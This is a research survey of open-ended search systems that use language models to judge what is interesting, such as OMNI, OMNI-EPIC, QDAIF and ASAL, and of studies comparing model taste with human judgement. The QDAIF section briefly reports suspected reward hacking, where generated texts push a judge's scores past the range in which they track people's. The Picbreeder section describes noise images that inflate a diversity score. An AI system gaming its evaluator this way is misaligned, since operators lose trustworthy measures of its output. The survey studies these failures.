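A preference model needs human answers about the artefacts it will judge, and new answers when the artefacts change. A large language model can start judging without them, because it has already been trained on text in which people describe what interests and bores them. Some open-ended systems therefore use one as a proxy observer, which judges artefacts during the search in place of a person.

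According to Hughes and colleagues, the proxy observer guides the system towards things that the real observer, outside the system, will find novel and can learn from. Earlier systems used simple signals for this, such as the error in an agent's estimate of future reward. A model trained on human data may make choices closer to a person's.

The need for such a stand-in grows with the size of the search. One of the searches below covered 262,144 simulations, which would take a person about 364 hours to view at five seconds each. Another produced 200 tasks, which someone could read in an afternoon.

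### How OMNI chooses what to practise

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose which task a game-playing agent should train on next. The agent learns by trial and error. The name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness".

OMNI first estimates learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing. It tests the agent at regular intervals and rescales the success rate so that random actions score 0:

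$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t_{\text{eval}} - t_{\text{random}}}{1 - t_{\text{random}}}$$

It then keeps two running averages of this number. One, $p_{\text{recent}}$, follows the test results closely. The other, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, averages $p_{\text{recent}}$ again and so lags behind it. A gap between them means that performance is changing:

$$LP = |f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1-2p)}$$

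The function $f$ magnifies changes on tasks the agent rarely completes. A gap between success rates of 10% and 20% counts about 13 times as much as one between 80% and 90%. Because gains and losses count equally in the formula, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. An agent that is getting better at collecting wood is also getting better at collecting two pieces, three pieces, and so on, and each counts as a separate task on which it can make progress.

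OMNI uses a language model to help label tasks as interesting or boring. It first labels the task with the highest success rate interesting. It then prompts the model to identify which other tasks are now boring, given that the agent can do this one well. It repeats both steps on the remaining tasks until every task has a label. If the agent is best at collecting wood, the model marks "collect 2 wood" up to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next interesting task might be placing a table.

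Finally, OMNI multiplies the learning-progress weight of every boring task by 0.001 and turns the weights into probabilities. The table uses invented weights to show the effect on a few tasks.

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Share of practice without the filter | Label | Share with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.1 | 5% | interesting | 19.9% |
| Collect 2 wood | 0.5 | 25% | boring | 0.1% |
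| Collect 3 wood | 0.5 | 25% | boring | 0.1% |
| Collect 4 wood | 0.5 | 25% | boring | 0.1% |
| Place a table | 0.3 | 15% | interesting | 59.8% |
| Collect a diamond | 0.1 | 5% | interesting | 19.9% |

Without the filter, the agent spends three quarters of its practice on collecting larger piles of wood. The filter shifts most of the practice to the table. The diamond also gets a larger share, even though the agent is hardly improving at it, because the filter frees up practice time for every task it doesn't mark as boring.

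### What the filter achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They listed 15 interesting tasks for it, 90 tasks that repeat these a set number of times, and 1,023 tasks that they treated as impossible. BabyAI is a grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions. AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, so the language model GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

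The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

| World | Random choice of task | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent learned more tasks in total, including boring ones that OMNI hardly ever chose for practice. A version in which Zhang and colleagues labelled the tasks by hand did no better than the one that used the language model.

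However, the Crafter prompt gave the model three worked examples, each of which marked numerical variants of a mastered task as boring. The BabyAI examples did the same for recombinations of mastered tasks. These two experiments therefore show that a model can extend a rule people have demonstrated, but not that it shares their sense of what is interesting. The kitchen prompt contained no examples, but the two methods compared with OMNI there practised randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. OMNI may therefore have done better as much because its tasks were feasible as because they were interesting.

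Another Crafter experiment shows how such a judge can go wrong and how a person can correct it. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The model marked them as boring, which would be sensible for a human player, but the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 reached with learning progress alone. They then explained in the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, and the total rose to 393.

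A fixed measure of how much two tasks differ in wording worked as well as the language model when the only boring tasks were numerical repeats. It did worse once the list included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". These differ more in wording from what the agent can already do than "collect coal" does, but they teach the agent less.

### Writing new worlds as code

OMNI could only choose tasks that its simulated worlds allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened this limit by having a language model write the worlds too. The system picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agent failed. It gives these to a language model, which describes a new task meant to be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. The system then turns the description into code that builds the scene, moves the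 objects, rewards the agent and ends the attempt. If the code doesn't run, the system sends the error message to the model, which tries again up to five times.

Before training starts, a model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. The model that proposes tasks is already prompted to make them interesting, but it sees only a small part of the archive, and judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then checking the wider literature.

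A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the skills of the robot that solved the most similar one. Separate generated code checks whether it has succeeded. For the task "run forward", the reward might increase with the robot's speed at every moment, while the success check tests only whether the robot has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the check, so it has less chance to exploit a flaw in it. But the same model writes the reward and the check, so both may be wrong if it misunderstands the task. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the check about success 72.7% of the time.

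If the robot fails, the model modifies the task, for example by simplifying the scene. After a set number of attempts, the system archives the task as a failure, which helps later proposals avoid the same difficulty. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check for interest rejected only one proposal. After the robot crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks.

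Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 rounds treating every task as solved. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the run produced moving platforms, levers and delivery tasks. When they removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks, the tasks became less varied. Fewer tasks were both solved and interesting, too. That second result is partly circular, because a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting.

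### Scoring both quality and kind

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model to judge whether a task is interesting, but they don't specify how interesting tasks should differ from each other. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) had a model judge both how good a text is and what kind of text it is. Their method, QDAIF, applies MAP-Elites to writing. In one test, it generated short stories about a spy and a politician and placed them in a grid by genre, from romance to horror, and by ending, from happy to tragic.

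In each round, QDAIF picks a story from the grid and puts it in a language model's prompt, which leads the model to write a similar one. A second model then answers questions about the new story, such as whether it is a good story on the requested topic. QDAIF records the probability the model gives to each possible answer, so even a yes-or-no question produces a graded score. MAP-Elites then uses these scores to update the grid.

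People still had to adjust the grid because the probabilities did not change evenly as the texts changed. Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards both ends of each scale, which better matched the differences they perceived.

QDAIF clearly beat every baseline on stories and on opinion pieces about plant-based food by the model's own scores, but the difference was smaller when people judged the texts. Co-authors and colleagues rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings gave QDAIF a combined score for quality and diversity of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for the simplest baseline, which sampled repeatedly from one prompt with three hand-written examples. The baseline's texts also had a higher average quality rating (4.13 against 3.90). People agreed with the model about what kind of text they were reading in 83% of cases, and with each other in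 80%.

Bradley and colleagues also suspect reward hacking. The model's quality scores mostly followed people's, but the correlation dropped for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. This weakness matters because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, which pushes every cell towards that range.

A person must also name the axes. When the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. In a poetry test where GPT-4 was both writer and judge, the search left some cells empty, including limericks. Bradley and colleagues then told the model which genre and tone to aim for in each round. This helped, but asking GPT-4 for a good poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone worked about as well. The evolutionary search may add little when a person can already list the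 kinds of output they want.

### Judging simulated worlds by eye

A proxy observer can also judge pictures. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that uses one to search for lifelike simulations. ASAL relies on CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The researcher chooses a family of simulations, such as the moving blobs of Lenia or the flocking creatures of Boids, and then one of three types of search.

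In one of these, the researcher writes a prompt and ASAL looks for a simulation whose images match it. The researcher can also write a sequence of prompts. Given "one cell" followed by "two cells", ASAL found rules under which a cell copies itself. This search has an objective, and CLIP measures the distance to it.

Another search has no target and looks for a simulation that keeps changing in ways that CLIP registers as new. If $z_T$ is CLIP's description of the image at time $T$, ASAL minimises

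$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\ \langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\right]$$

At each moment $T$, the formula finds the earlier image most similar to the current one and records the similarity. A simulation that freezes or repeats itself has a high average similarity and scores poorly. Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that has fascinated people for decades. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is reassuring but not very precise, because that group contains about 13,000 rules.

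The remaining search collects simulations that look as different from each other as possible. In a visual comparison, CLIP produced more meaningful variety than a measure based on raw pixels, and another image model did nearly as well.

The researcher's choice of simulation matters at least as much as the judge. Kumar and colleagues did not search for lasting novelty in Lenia or Boids because early experiments suggested that these simulations would soon stop producing it. They also left out a more flexible family of simulations because they suspected it would produce change without meaningful structure.

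*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ASAL++, a successor to ASAL in which the researcher no longer chooses each new target, one of their main controls. A second model proposes the target, and ASAL then searches for a simulation that matches it.

### Newer judges

*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) splits a user's instruction into separate requirements. A language model marks each requirement as met or unmet and writes criticism that guides the next revision. This keeps the search close to the request, but gives no credit for a good result that the user didn't ask for.

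*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies quality diversity to recommendations, such as which of 6,332 companies Disney should consider buying. The list of companies is fixed, so only the reasons for choosing them are open-ended. A judge model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and admits it if it is novel. Otherwise, the recommendation must beat its nearest neighbour in a comparison that hides which of the two is new. The judge comes from a different model family than the model that writes the recommendations, because models tend to favour their own output. A run of 1,000 recommendations cost between about \$13 and \$62 to write and judge, which helps explain why developers use models for this work.

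With the stronger of two writing models, the model judge gave the full method an average quality score of 2.91 out of 10 for Disney, compared with 2.40 for its simplest variant. Another test used readers' star ratings of children's books instead of the judge's scores, and the variants came out about equal. However, the star ratings are an imperfect check on the judge because readers were rating the book itself, so a better reason for recommending it could not raise its rating.

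*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* found clear differences between the pictures bred by its vision-language models and those bred by Picbreeder's users. A possible response is to learn from choices people have already made. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, trained a simple model to predict which theorems mathematicians list as main results, give names to, or include in collections. The model uses features such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on. It predicted these choices about as well as a language-model judge, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. An operator can also inspect the simple model's weights to see what it rewards.

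### What people still control

In all these designs, people decide a good deal before the search begins and very little once it is running.

| System | What people set | What models decide |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter | The list of tasks, the prompt, its examples and the penalty for boring tasks | Which tasks are boring |
| OMNI-EPIC | The starting tasks, the robot, the simulator and the prompts | New tasks and their code, whether they are interesting, and how to check success |
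| QDAIF | The topic, the starting examples, the axes and cells, and the questions put to the judge | The texts, their quality and their kind |
| ASAL | The family of simulations, the type of search and any target prompts | How similar two images are, or an image and a prompt |
| QD-Rec | The list of items, the profile of the person or company being advised, and the starting entries | The reasons, their novelty and, in most tests, their quality |

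Operators also set the length of a run and can stop it early. Stopping limits the damage from a bad judge but doesn't redirect the search. Unlike dog breeders, these operators set the conditions and let a model select. They can still read the results, change the prompt and start again, as Zhang and colleagues did with the synonyms.

### Correcting the judge during the search

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. They therefore propose *open-endedness with human feedback*, in which a pretrained language model guides the search from the start. People would evaluate some of the model's judgements, developers would train it further on these evaluations, and the search would continue with the corrected model. They could repeat this cycle as often as necessary. The corrections could remove mistakes, teach the model about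 unfamiliar skills, or adapt it to a particular field. This should require fewer human answers than training a preference model from scratch, because people would only have to correct what the language model gets wrong.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version, so there are no results to report. Several projects have built parts of it:

- The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers compare its language-model judge with human experts at each major update, and retrain the judge if it has become much less accurate.
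- *PromptOps* (2026) keeps revising a judge's prompt as feedback arrives, but its experiments use labels from existing datasets in place of live human feedback.
- Ding and colleagues collected new simulated answers during a search, but used them to learn the archive's axes.

The first two do not involve open-ended search, and the third does not correct a judge of what is interesting. So we don't know whether human corrections would keep such a judge reliable, or how many corrections that would take. A fair test would be to run the same search with a frozen judge and with a corrected one, then have people who made none of the corrections compare the results.

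Correcting the judge also does not restore what it has already discarded. OMNI cuts the weight of boring tasks to a thousandth but keeps them on its list, so a corrected judge could bring them back. OMNI-EPIC discards boring tasks before training, and QDAIF overwrites the lower-scoring text in each cell, so those tasks and texts would be permanently lost unless the operator had saved copies.

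## How closely automated judgements of interest match people's

OMNI and related designs use a model to judge what is interesting, on the assumption that people would mostly agree. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test that assumption. They differ mainly in what they use as evidence of human judgement. Some use pictures or theorems that people selected, while others use citations, expert ratings or the results of experiments.

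### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* puts vision-language models in the role of Picbreeder's users. Sessions worked much as they did on the website, but each started with a sample of 100 images from the shared archive and lasted 20 generations. Each run had 2,000 sessions and produced 2,000 images. The experimenters repeated every setting with six random seeds, nearly always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the results with the archive that people had bred.

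They used four measures:

- Recognisable objects: a model similar to CLIP compares the images with 1,824 nouns for things that can be pictured. The score is high if most nouns have at least one image that fits them well.
- Visual variety: a program picks 100 images that are as unlike each other as possible, then finds how large a sphere it must draw around each one to cover the whole archive. Near-copies need only small spheres, so a larger radius means more variety.
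- Variety of meaning: this is the same calculation, applied to one-sentence captions that Gemini writes for the images.
- Tree balance: this describes the archive's family tree, and is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

| Who made the choices | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
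| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model that remembers one step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model that remembers the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, with a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

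In the default setting, where the model remembered one step, its archives came close to the human archive in recognisable objects but were hardly more varied than archives bred by chance. The closeness in recognisable objects is probably due partly to the prompt. It told the models to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, which score well on a measure built on common nouns, whereas Picbreeder's users could breed whatever they liked.

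The models often repeated themselves, and their archives contained dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. In early trials, where they could publish at any time, they published almost every small change to an image they already favoured, so the experimenters fixed the session length. The models also kept branching from the same few images, and their lineages changed in smaller steps than users' lineages did. One of their cars descended from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, a less surprising route than the users' path from a face to a car.

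Models that remembered one step did much better than models with no memory, because those without memory often published duplicates. More memory didn't reliably help. With ten steps of memory, several runs filled up with almost photographic images of soda cans seen from above. The images became varied again when the model could see the whole session, but in those runs it was also told to explain how each published image was new, so the added memory may not have been the cause.

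Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones increased variety without making the images less recognisable. Replacing more than that made the images less sharp.

The experimenters also had a language model write up to 1,000 personality traits, such as searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and gave one to each session. With only ten personalities, sessions that shared one tended to stay in their own part of the archive. Those seeking the red of terracotta clay published a large set of nearly identical red rectangles. With 1,000, a session rarely found earlier work from its own personality among the 100 images it was offered, so it had to build on images that others had bred. This produced the most varied archives, which were slightly more varied in meaning than the human archive.

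However, noisy grey patterns that depicted nothing made up 10 to 20% of these archives and hardly appeared in other settings. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* suggests that they work like adversarial images, in which a model detects something that people don't see. If Gemini's captions for the noise varied widely, the noise would have raised the score that exceeded the human one. An operator who relied on that score would have concluded that the model had matched people.

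Gemini 3 Pro was a worse stand-in for people than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it repeatedly published mushroom-like shapes. The experiment compares whole archives rather than single decisions, so it doesn't show how often a model would pick the same picture as a person who saw the same 15 options.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

In mathematics, automated judgements can be compared with people's one choice at a time, because a formal library records exactly what each theorem states and which earlier results its proof uses. Gangloff worked mainly with Mathlib, a large library for the Lean proof checker, whose contributors mark, list or name some of its theorems. Gangloff treats each of these selections as evidence of interest, assuming that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. This won't always hold, since people also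 select theorems for their usefulness in teaching.

The table gives the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out higher than one they didn't, when both are from the same branch of mathematics. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
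| All computable features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

A program can compute these features as soon as someone has proved the theorem. Data on how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions, so a system that has to judge its own results immediately does not need that data.

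The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and for this table it received only the statements. When it also received the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on curated lists to its knowledge of the results that courses and surveys present as landmarks. Such knowledge does not help a judge recognise a new landmark.

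Gangloff also asked whether different groups value the same things. He fitted one shared set of weights for the features, and then measured how much of each group's signal survives when the shared weights replace its own:

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{shared}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

Here $A$ is the probability used in the table, and subtracting 0.5 removes the score expected from guessing. For main results, the shared weights give $A = 0.758$ and the group's own weights give 0.783, so $s$ is 0.258/0.283, or 91%. For named theorems $s$ is 98%, and for curated lists it is 99%. Giving each branch of mathematics its own weights did not improve the predictions, although individual authors had small, stable preferences.

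These percentages cover only the aspects of interest that the features capture. The agreement also broke down for some mathematical results in Metamath, another formal library, where the shared weights from Mathlib ranked elementary laws with ordinary names, such as the commutative law, below unnamed results more often than above them.

The methods did much worse on close variants of the same theorem. For 1,467 selected theorems, Gangloff had a language model write dull alternatives, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The features scored 62%, but this came from measuring how well a statement followed from the text before it in the file, which the contributors had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without that information the features scored 33%, against 21% for guessing in that test, and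 this advantage mostly disappeared on kinds of variant they had not been fitted to. An open-ended search system that mutates its past artefacts mostly produces close variants, so its judge constantly has to make this kind of choice.

Contributors' choices of important definitions were also difficult to predict. The features scored 0.609 and the judge scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. In this respect, definitions resemble stepping stones to later results.

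### Learning taste from citations

Few fields have a record of people's choices as neat as a formal library, but nearly all research has citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had received significantly more citations. They trained language models to predict the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

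The best judge improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which appeared after the training period. A version trained only on computer science also improved at judging physics and mathematics. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same academic or covered closely related topics, so well-known names and fashionable subjects can't explain all of the improvement.

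The judge may still have learned to predict attention more than quality. Training on citations also raised its accuracy at predicting which paper would attract more attention online, from 78.1% to 86.3%. In an example from Tong and colleagues, its reasoning is based partly on publication dates and "citation momentum". The judge also improved at predicting reviewers' scores for a machine-learning conference. Those scores are better evidence of merit, though reviewers may also favour familiar kinds of work.

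Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to reward a second model as it learned to propose research ideas. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the same model before training in 81.5% of cases. But the figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge that had not been trained on the citation data, so citations account for only part of the gain. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

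### Comparing proposals with the papers that followed

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models arrive at the ideas that researchers go on to pursue. Six models were given the literature of four areas of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, and wrote over 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with papers that the same research communities published between January and August 2026. Another language model summarised each proposal and paper under headings such as problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and checked which headings matched between them.

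Two researchers rarely have the same idea either, so Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the 2026 papers matched each other. The proposals reached about 26% of that human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The proposals matched researchers' problems and motivations far more often than researchers' approaches. For instance, one paper tried to reduce the overhead of moving parts of a large model in and out of memory by retraining the component that selects those parts. A proposal on the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next.

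Some of this gap could be due to the small number of proposals, since a typical set had 300, against up to 5,188 papers. But when Zhong and colleagues made some sets up to 17 times larger, matching rose only a little and then levelled off.

A low match could mean that the models propose weak research directions, or that they propose good ones nobody has tried. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. The proposals averaged 38.5 out of 100 overall and the papers 49.5. Proposals with no human counterpart scored about as low overall as the other proposals, and reviewers thought them less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

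That is a fair claim about averages, but an open-ended system is supposed to find rare exceptions, and the reviewers saw only 48 unmatched proposals. If one proposal in a thousand were an overlooked opportunity, the full set would contain about 90, and a sample of 48 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their ratings.

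The number of human ideas a model matches is also a poor guide to the quality of its ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most of the six models, yet its proposals received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its proposals scored 46.9, nearly as high as the papers.

### Experts who disagree

If experts disagree about which idea is better, no single judge can match all of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. At first, two researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% among the revised preferences they felt strongly about. Some of the original disagreements were substantive, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

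Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, and estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The test also leaves out cases where experts remained divided, so it doesn't show how models judge ideas that some experts admire and others dismiss.

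Other studies find similar weaknesses. According to *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges agree with a panel's ranking of research proposals less than individual human reviewers do, even when their scores are close to the panel's average. For example, if a panel gives two proposals 6.2 and 6.0 and a judge gives them 6.0 and 6.2, each score is off by only 0.2, but the ranking is reversed. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models concentrate on technical validity and give novelty too little attention. Models aren't reliable on technical matters either. Zhong and colleagues cite a test of 12 models on real research proposals (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

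One response is to learn one person's taste instead of a community's. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, then predicted each researcher's choices on ten more pairs. Their system rates every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts with general weights for these criteria, adjusts them to the individual, and adds rules for special cases.

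The personalised system scored 0.693, where 1 means predicting every choice correctly and confident choices count for more. The general weights alone scored 0.680. Over 70 test pairs, that difference amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction, so the system learned little about most of these researchers from 15 comparisons. But two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, and a general judge must be wrong about one of them each time they disagree. The personalised system predicted more of those conflicting choices than simply reweighting the criteria did.

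Fan and colleagues also had 20 researchers from several fields explore proposals in a live system. The personalised ranking and a language model given the same history sometimes favoured different proposals. In 68% of those cases, excluding ties, the researchers engaged more with the personalised choice.

These disagreements are compatible with Gangloff's finding that interest is largely shared, because his evaluators were mostly groups, such as everyone who writes documentation for Mathlib. Combining many people's choices averages out much of the difference between their tastes.

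### When people carry out the ideas

Even experts who agree may be wrong about which ideas will work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their project and writing a short paper, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table uses a scale from 1 to 10 to compare these reviews with ratings of the same ideas before anyone had tried them.

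| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas began well ahead and finished behind, although the final difference was too small to be statistically reliable with 43 projects. Their scores fell further than the other group's, and that difference was reliable on all four ratings.

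Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were too ambitious for anyone to complete in three months. Much of the early excitement about one came from its plan to have native speakers of several languages evaluate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. However, the AI ideas' scores fell just as far when Si and colleagues left out the six projects with this kind of change.

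Within each group, the early ratings were almost useless for predicting the later ones. The correlation for effectiveness was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, which would mean that ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. But with only 24 ideas, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could easily be due to chance. The ideas also covered only new ways of prompting language models, and both the model and the field have changed since. Still, a judge that perfectly reproduced these experts' first impressions would have been little help in choosing which projects to carry out.

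Scoring a judge by results avoids this problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models and human experts to design experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. They measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

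This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results in *TASTE*, because the two tasks are very different and the studies tested partly different models. The models in *TasteVal* saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, so they could recover from a bad guess. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and made sure each had a score. Their test therefore shows that models can be better than experts at making progress on a given problem, but it doesn't measure how well they choose problems worth working on.

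### Past choices as a standard

Citations, curated lists and later papers reflect what a community already values. An automated judge may agree with them because it recognises good work or because it has learned the community's habits, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

A test that rewards picking the more cited of two papers can penalise a judge for recognising important work before the field does. Suppose that in ten of 1,000 pairs, the less cited paper is an important departure that the field will appreciate only in 20 years. A judge that recognises all ten and otherwise agrees with the field scores 99%, while one that always agrees with the field scores 100%. Training on these labels would push the first judge towards the field's view. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

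Testing on newer work doesn't solve this, because the mathematicians who wrote it learned from much the same books and teachers as their predecessors. Such a test can show that a judge isn't just recalling which papers became famous. Gangloff's judge passed one, doing slightly better on papers that appeared after its release than on older ones.

These records also contain only work that someone thought worth writing down. A contributor thought even the Mathlib theorems that nobody singled out were worth proving. An open-ended system may produce mostly artefacts that no person would have bothered to make, and some unlike anything in the records. Accuracy at ranking human work may not carry over to either kind.

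The alternatives also have drawbacks. Experts can reward ideas that depart from what their field values, but Si and colleagues' results suggest that they often can't tell from a proposal whether an idea will work. An experiment can succeed regardless of what the field thinks of it, but it needs a measure of success, which a search without an objective lacks. The experiment may also come too early to show the value of a stepping stone.

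None of these studies tested whether a model could distinguish papers that their field ignored for years and later found important from papers that deserved to be ignored. This would be a harder test. The model would have to learn only from texts written before the field changed its mind, because otherwise it could recall the outcome.

Without such evidence, an operator has reason not to let a model make every choice, even if its judgements closely match people's. The random selections in the Picbreeder replication suggest that leaving some choices to chance may do little harm.

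## Bringing unexpected and important results to people's attention

Random choices can keep a search varied, but they don't help a person decide which results to look at. A system may produce thousands of artefacts while its operator has time to inspect only a few dozen, so Hughes and colleagues want the system itself to point people to unexpected and possibly important ones. To do so, it needs a way to choose which few artefacts are worth the operator's time.

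Scientists who use AI already have a version of this problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK for *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. Checking takes time too. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. The average saving was nearly seven hours a week, so a quarter of it is about an hour and three quarters.

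These are people's impressions, not counts of hypotheses, and recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If most were poor, less would be lost by leaving them untested, but someone would still have to read them to find that out. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

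### Rare, surprising, interesting and important

A filter can select for several properties that people easily confuse. Suppose a system searches a hospital's records for patterns and reports whatever it finds. Each hypothetical finding below has one of these properties but lacks at least one other.

| Property | What it means | A finding that has it | What the finding lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Few other artefacts resemble it | One patient is 190 years old, because of a typing error | Interest and importance |
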